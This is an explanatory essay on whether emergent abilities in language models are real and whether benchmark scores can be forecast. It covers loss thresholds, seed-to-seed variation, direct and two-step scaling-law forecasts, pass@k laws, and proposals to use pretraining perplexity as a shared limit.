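A well-chosen metric removes some but not all of the irregularity in benchmark scores, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie and colleagues) concluded from the literature. One of the two papers it cites for this, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of compute.

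Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested their checkpoints on twelve English and Chinese benchmarks. Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start. Scores on the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam collection called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the maths problems in GSM8K, stayed at chance until the loss fell to a threshold of about 2.2, then rose gradually rather than jumping.

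On the two exam benchmarks, choice probability showed the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. If the right answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that always gives each letter 0.25 has a score of 0.75. The second score is half the first, and lower is better, but neither model has used the question. The trained models did no better than 0.75 until the loss fell to 2.2.

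Schaeffer et al. (2024) interpret the LaMDA graphs in the 2023 paper in the same way. If that paper divided each Brier score by the number of options, as they suspect, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, and this threshold was not visible in the continuous metric.

The probability a model gives to wrong answers can explain part of this pattern. A model that learns to reply with a letter will make all four letters more probable, so the log likelihood of the right one improves even while its probability relative to the four choices stays at 0.25. This is why Du and colleagues reject the smooth likelihood curves of Xia and colleagues as evidence against emergence. But this mechanism does not explain why the right answer starts to become more probable than the wrong ones at a loss of 2.2 rather than 2.5 or 1.9. Schaeffer and colleagues mention the finding in their review of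 earlier work but do not try to explain it. The mechanism does not apply to GSM8K, which has no listed wrong answers. Du and colleagues did not test GSM8K with a continuous metric, so all-or-nothing marking may partly explain its threshold.

A threshold in loss is not necessarily unpredictable. If loss follows $L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$, an ability that appears at loss $\eta$ appears at a compute of

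$$C = \left(\frac{A}{\eta - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Du and colleagues do the equivalent calculation for model size. Nobody knows $\eta$ until some model has passed it, but that model can take fairly little compute to train. The 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the threshold too, and its training took about $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations, an eighteenth of what the largest model used. The value 2.2 applies only to the training text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used.

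### Runs that differ only by chance

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many models of the same size that differed only in their random seeds. In one experiment, they trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that had mostly learned to handle the longer numbers and those that had not.

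As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trains one model per size may therefore see a sudden breakthrough or a smooth curve, depending on the random seeds. No model succeeded until the networks had three layers, and then some did very well, so that change was abrupt even across all the runs.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, so harsh scoring did not cause them.

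They found something similar on MMLU. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, reset the final layers of each to random values, and trained the copies further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near 0%. At 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all the copies scored around chance or better. With a model three times the size, this already happened at 10%.

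The wrong-answer mechanism cannot explain these clusters. The copies that scored near 0% on four-option questions, far below guessing, did so because they put their probability outside the four options instead of replying in the required form. Rescaling the probabilities over the options would have hidden this failure. The loss on the MMLU answers also fell into two clusters, although the overall training loss formed only one. So in these runs the log likelihood of the right answer, which Schaeffer and colleagues treat as the predictable starting point, varied unpredictably from seed to seed. However, the models were small or partly reset, and repeating the experiment with hundreds of full-sized models would cost far too much.

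Later work suggests that emergent abilities have a cause inside the network. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, up to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared suddenly, and at random, when a model learned the attention patterns a task needs, which determine the earlier tokens it draws on at each point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary. Neither result depends on a comparison with listed wrong answers. But the changes in the second paper are not in task scores, so we can't tell from them whether a benchmark score would jump.

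### When only a fully right answer is useful

Another reply to the mirage argument is that harsh metrics do create the jumps but are often the right metrics. A sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong, and a program with one bad token may not run. According to Quanta Magazine, Jason Wei has defended the original claims by arguing that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this argument, and the 2023 paper had already noted that the best metric may depend on what people want.

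The reply is right that usefulness can rise sharply. If a five-token answer is useful only when every token is correct, raising the probability of each correct token from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the model about nineteen times as useful, and a smoother metric would hide this. But a sharp rise can still be predictable, because a forecaster can predict a smoother quantity and convert it into the score. For written answers that the model samples at random, the log likelihood of the right answer is enough. For multiple-choice questions, the forecaster also needs the probabilities of the wrong answers. For abilities like those that Zhao and colleagues studied, the forecaster also needs the probability that a training run succeeds at all.

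## Whether benchmark scores can be forecast all the same

Developers still forecast benchmark scores, because they have to choose what to train before they can test it. Some use a *two-step forecast*, which predicts a loss from compute and then accuracy from that loss. Others use a *direct forecast*, which fits a single curve to predict accuracy from compute. The best published direct forecasts are off by about two points on average, under conditions that limit their use.

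### Two-step forecasts

A two-step forecast starts from an ordinary scaling law for a loss $L$. An S-shaped curve then usually converts the loss into accuracy $Q$:

$$Q = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here $b$ is the score from guessing, $a$ is the largest possible gain over guessing, $L_0$ is the loss at which a model has made half that gain, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. $L$ is often the average negative log likelihood of the benchmark's right answers, rather than the loss on general text. This loss leaves out the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers, so the S-shaped curve has to account for their average effect. It can do so only if those probabilities keep changing with $L$ in larger models as they did in the small ones.

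Meta used this method for its largest Llama 3 model (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It fitted the loss curve to models trained with at most $10^{22}$ operations and forecast the ARC Challenge score of the largest model, which was trained with $3.8 \times 10^{25}$. The forecast was only slightly too low. However, Meta fitted the S-shaped curve to both the small models and its older Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute, so it had to extrapolate only the loss curve all the way from the small models to the largest one.

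*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia et al., 2024) forecast the benchmark scores of a 7-billion- and a 13-billion-parameter model from a "ladder" of small models, trained with about 1% of the compute used for the two larger ones. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecasts were within 2 points of the actual scores for both models. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, and these were often benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more.

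Errors in the two curves can add up. If $a = 0.7$ and $k = 5$, accuracy changes by about 0.9 percentage points for every 0.01 of loss at the steepest part of the S-shaped curve. An error of 0.02 in the predicted loss therefore shifts the predicted accuracy there by about 1.8 points, before counting any error in the S-shaped curve itself.

### A direct forecast within two points

The strongest evidence that benchmark scores are predictable comes from Krajewski and colleagues at Apple. They ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

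$$-\ln Q' = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}, \qquad Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{guess}}}{1 - Q_{\text{guess}}}$$

$Q'$ is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. They estimated the accuracy from guessing, $Q_{\text{guess}}$, for each multiple-choice benchmark by averaging the scores of ten tiny models.

Although the formula has only two parameters, it can produce an S-shaped curve. In an invented example, a model scores 40% on a four-option benchmark with $\alpha = 0.2$. Its $Q'$ is 0.20, so $-\ln Q'$ is 1.61, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that by $10^{-0.2} \approx 0.63$. Starting from a hundredth of this model's compute and increasing tenfold each time, the accuracies are 26, 31, 40, 52, 65, 75 and 83%. Someone who saw only the first two scores might think the models had almost none of the ability, although all seven scores lie on the same curve.

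Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to models trained with between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, then checked it on models with up to 6.7 times more. Over twelve benchmarks the average absolute error was 2.0 points. It was 0.7 points on ARC Challenge, 3.0 on HellaSwag and 5.6 on GSM8K. They also compared four methods:

| Method | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error (points) |
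|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law for $-\ln Q'$ | 2.0% | 1.5 |
| Direct, more flexible curve with a bend | 2.7% | 2.0 |
| Two-step, straight line from loss to accuracy | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| Two-step, S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy | 6.4% | 4.7 |

This comparison probably leaves out some of the twelve benchmarks, because the same power law had a relative error of 4.7% on the full set. The six multiple-choice benchmarks average 1.9%, close to the 2.0% in the comparison. The average absolute error was 1.5 points on multiple choice and 2.6 points on the other six benchmarks, where the model has to produce its own answer. So having wrong answers to choose from did not make the multiple-choice benchmarks harder to forecast than the others, at least over this distance.

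I would not take the table as proof that two-step forecasts are inferior in general.

 

Bhagia and colleagues also came within 2 points on four benchmarks, and they extrapolated much further in compute. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the poor two-step results to compounding errors, and write that the two-step curves often fitted the smaller models better than the direct curves did. On average, though, the two-step curves fitted worse, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation a curve accounts for) of 0.94 and 0.97, against 0.99 for both direct curves. Part of the gap between the methods may therefore come from a poorly fitting curve rather than from having two steps.

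### The conditions on the two-point error

All the models behind that figure used the same training recipe, with one data mixture and 20 training tokens per parameter. The token ratio is the easiest condition to relax. A version of the law with separate terms for parameters and tokens had an average error of 1.8 points on held-out runs, including runs with 160 tokens per parameter. The data mixture matters more. When Krajewski and colleagues trained only on the web text collection C4, scores on code and maths stayed at chance, and only eight of the twelve benchmarks rose more than 10 points above chance.

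They also fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. Some such cutoff is necessary because the law uses the logarithm of $Q'$, which is undefined when $Q'$ is negative. Near chance, sampling error can easily make it negative. On a 1,000-item benchmark, a score of 26% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is more than its lead over guessing. But the cutoff means the law can't forecast when scores on a benchmark will first rise above chance, since fitting it requires several models that have already done so.

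Under these conditions, the result is compatible with Schaeffer et al. (2024), because single items can be erratic while a benchmark's average is smooth. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute turns 150 of 1,000 items from wrong to right and 90 from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by 6 points. If the next tenfold increase produces a similar net gain, a forecaster can predict the score without knowing which items will change. A direct forecast also doesn't need the probabilities of the wrong answers, because the smaller models' scores already reflect their effect. The forecast would fail if that effect changed, for example if larger models began to choose wrong answers based on a misconception that smaller models had not learned. Such a change is unlikely over a 6.7-fold increase in compute.

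### Why only 39% of tasks looked predictable

Lourie and colleagues found that only 18 of 46 tasks scaled predictably, but that result is not directly comparable with an average error of two points. They plotted scores against loss rather than compute, and asked whether the points lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation, such as exponentiating the loss. This tests the step from loss to accuracy without forecasting a larger model's score. Their tasks also included some from BIG-Bench, whereas the Apple experiments used twelve popular benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues themselves warn that mixed collections like BIG-Bench can produce jumps and reversals.

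Forecasting a benchmark score from loss also requires choosing a text to measure the loss on. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. Among models with the same loss on C4, those trained on RedPajama scored better, but the order reversed when loss was measured on computer code. A direct forecast from compute avoids this problem because compute doesn't depend on a test text.

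The set of wrong answers can also differ between studies. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, looked clean in one group's experiments and erratic in another's, and the group with the erratic scores offered fewer answer choices. Other details differed too, so the number of choices may not be the cause, but a score that depends on the wrong answers can change when an evaluator removes some of them.

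Hu and colleagues avoid choosing a formula by training a small neural network on the records of 144 training runs. The network predicted accuracy over the last 80% of a new run from the first 20%, with an average error of 1.99 points on 66 tasks. S-shaped curves fitted to loss had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers supplied the true future loss. A version of the network that used past accuracies and no losses was also more accurate than the curves on nine of ten main benchmarks, which suggests that a benchmark's past scores are often a better guide than average loss. However, predicting the rest of a run already under way is easier than predicting a larger model's scores from smaller models.

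### Forecasts for answers the model writes itself

If the wrong answers listed in multiple-choice questions were the only obstacle, scores on written answers should be easy to forecast. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares three authors with the 2024 paper, is about one such score, *pass@k*. This is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts at a problem succeeds. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.02 and a pass@100 of about 0.87.

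They tested checkpoints of eight Pythia models on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Then they ran the kind of backtest that the 2024 paper lacked. The target was the 12-billion-parameter model at 300 billion tokens, or about $2.16 \times 10^{22}$ operations. They fitted this law to cheaper checkpoints only, gradually raising the compute limit:

$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k) = E_k + \frac{A_k}{C^{\alpha_k}}$$

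On GSM8K, forecasts for $k = 1$ and $k = 100$ became reliable once the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error then levelled off at around 10% of the score's negative logarithm, which can be a large error in the score itself. If the true pass rate were 2%, errors of that size would give forecasts of 1.4% or 3.0%. For $k = 10{,}000$, the fit needed models with at least about a thirtieth of the target's compute.

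The fitted floor $E_k$ shows how much such a law depends on the models it was fitted to. For a single attempt at GSM8K, the floor is about 2, which would mean that no amount of compute could raise the pass rate above $e^{-2}$, or 14%. Yet the errors that Krajewski and colleagues report imply GSM8K scores of around 58%, from models with less than twice the compute of the largest Pythia model. Their training mixture included a set of maths problems with worked reasoning. The two groups also sampled and scored answers differently, but the gap is still a strong reason not to apply a law fitted on one data mixture to another.

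The follow-up also tried to predict pass rates from the probability that each model gave to the benchmark's worked solutions. On GSM8K, the parameters of this fit were stable over about five orders of magnitude of compute, a much wider range than for the compute law. On MATH, its exponent was stable over only about two orders of magnitude, compared with three for the compute law's exponent. Its forecast errors were similar to those of the other laws, even though its parameters were more stable on GSM8K. Using this fit before training a model would also require predicting the probability that the model will give to the solutions, which makes it another two-step forecast.

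A model can reach the right answer in many ways, so it is unclear why the probability of one worked solution should predict success at all, and the researchers leave the question open. Their results do show that removing the listed wrong answers is not enough to make long-range forecasts easy, though they did not test multiple-choice scores for comparison.

### Loss as a measure of the strongest models

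The proposal by OpenAI's Pachocki to base shared limits on perplexity requires knowing how loss relates to ability, much as a two-step forecast does. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on its own unpublished code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it fell to about 0.76. That relationship became known only afterwards. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

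Even the loss was hard to predict by date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This does not contradict the scaling laws, because they relate loss to compute under a fixed training recipe, and developers can change both the compute and the recipe at any time.

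Anthropic's Kaplan pointed out that loss does not depend on *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good outputs. Press accounts of Kaplan's figures give the following examples, with scores from Anthropic's own capability index, on which higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
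| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o and o1 have nearly equal losses. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from a Japanese news site, lists all four models, of which GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below o1 and o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

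The gap between GPT-4o and o1 comes from what developers do after pretraining. Schaeffer et al. (2024) describe a different gap, between a single model's probability for the right answer and its score, which exists even if training stops after pretraining. Someone could perfectly forecast every wrong answer's probability at the end of pretraining and still not know how much reinforcement learning will add to the score. Reasoning models such as o1 also write out long chains of working before they answer, so their scores don't come from comparing the log likelihoods of listed options.

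The later stages of training can account for much of a model's progress. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although a change of tokenizer may have distorted the comparison. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. He estimated that, at a fixed perplexity, their scores on a broad capability index rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the same held for the leading developers, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would apply under a cap, because developers would then have to find their improvements after pretraining.
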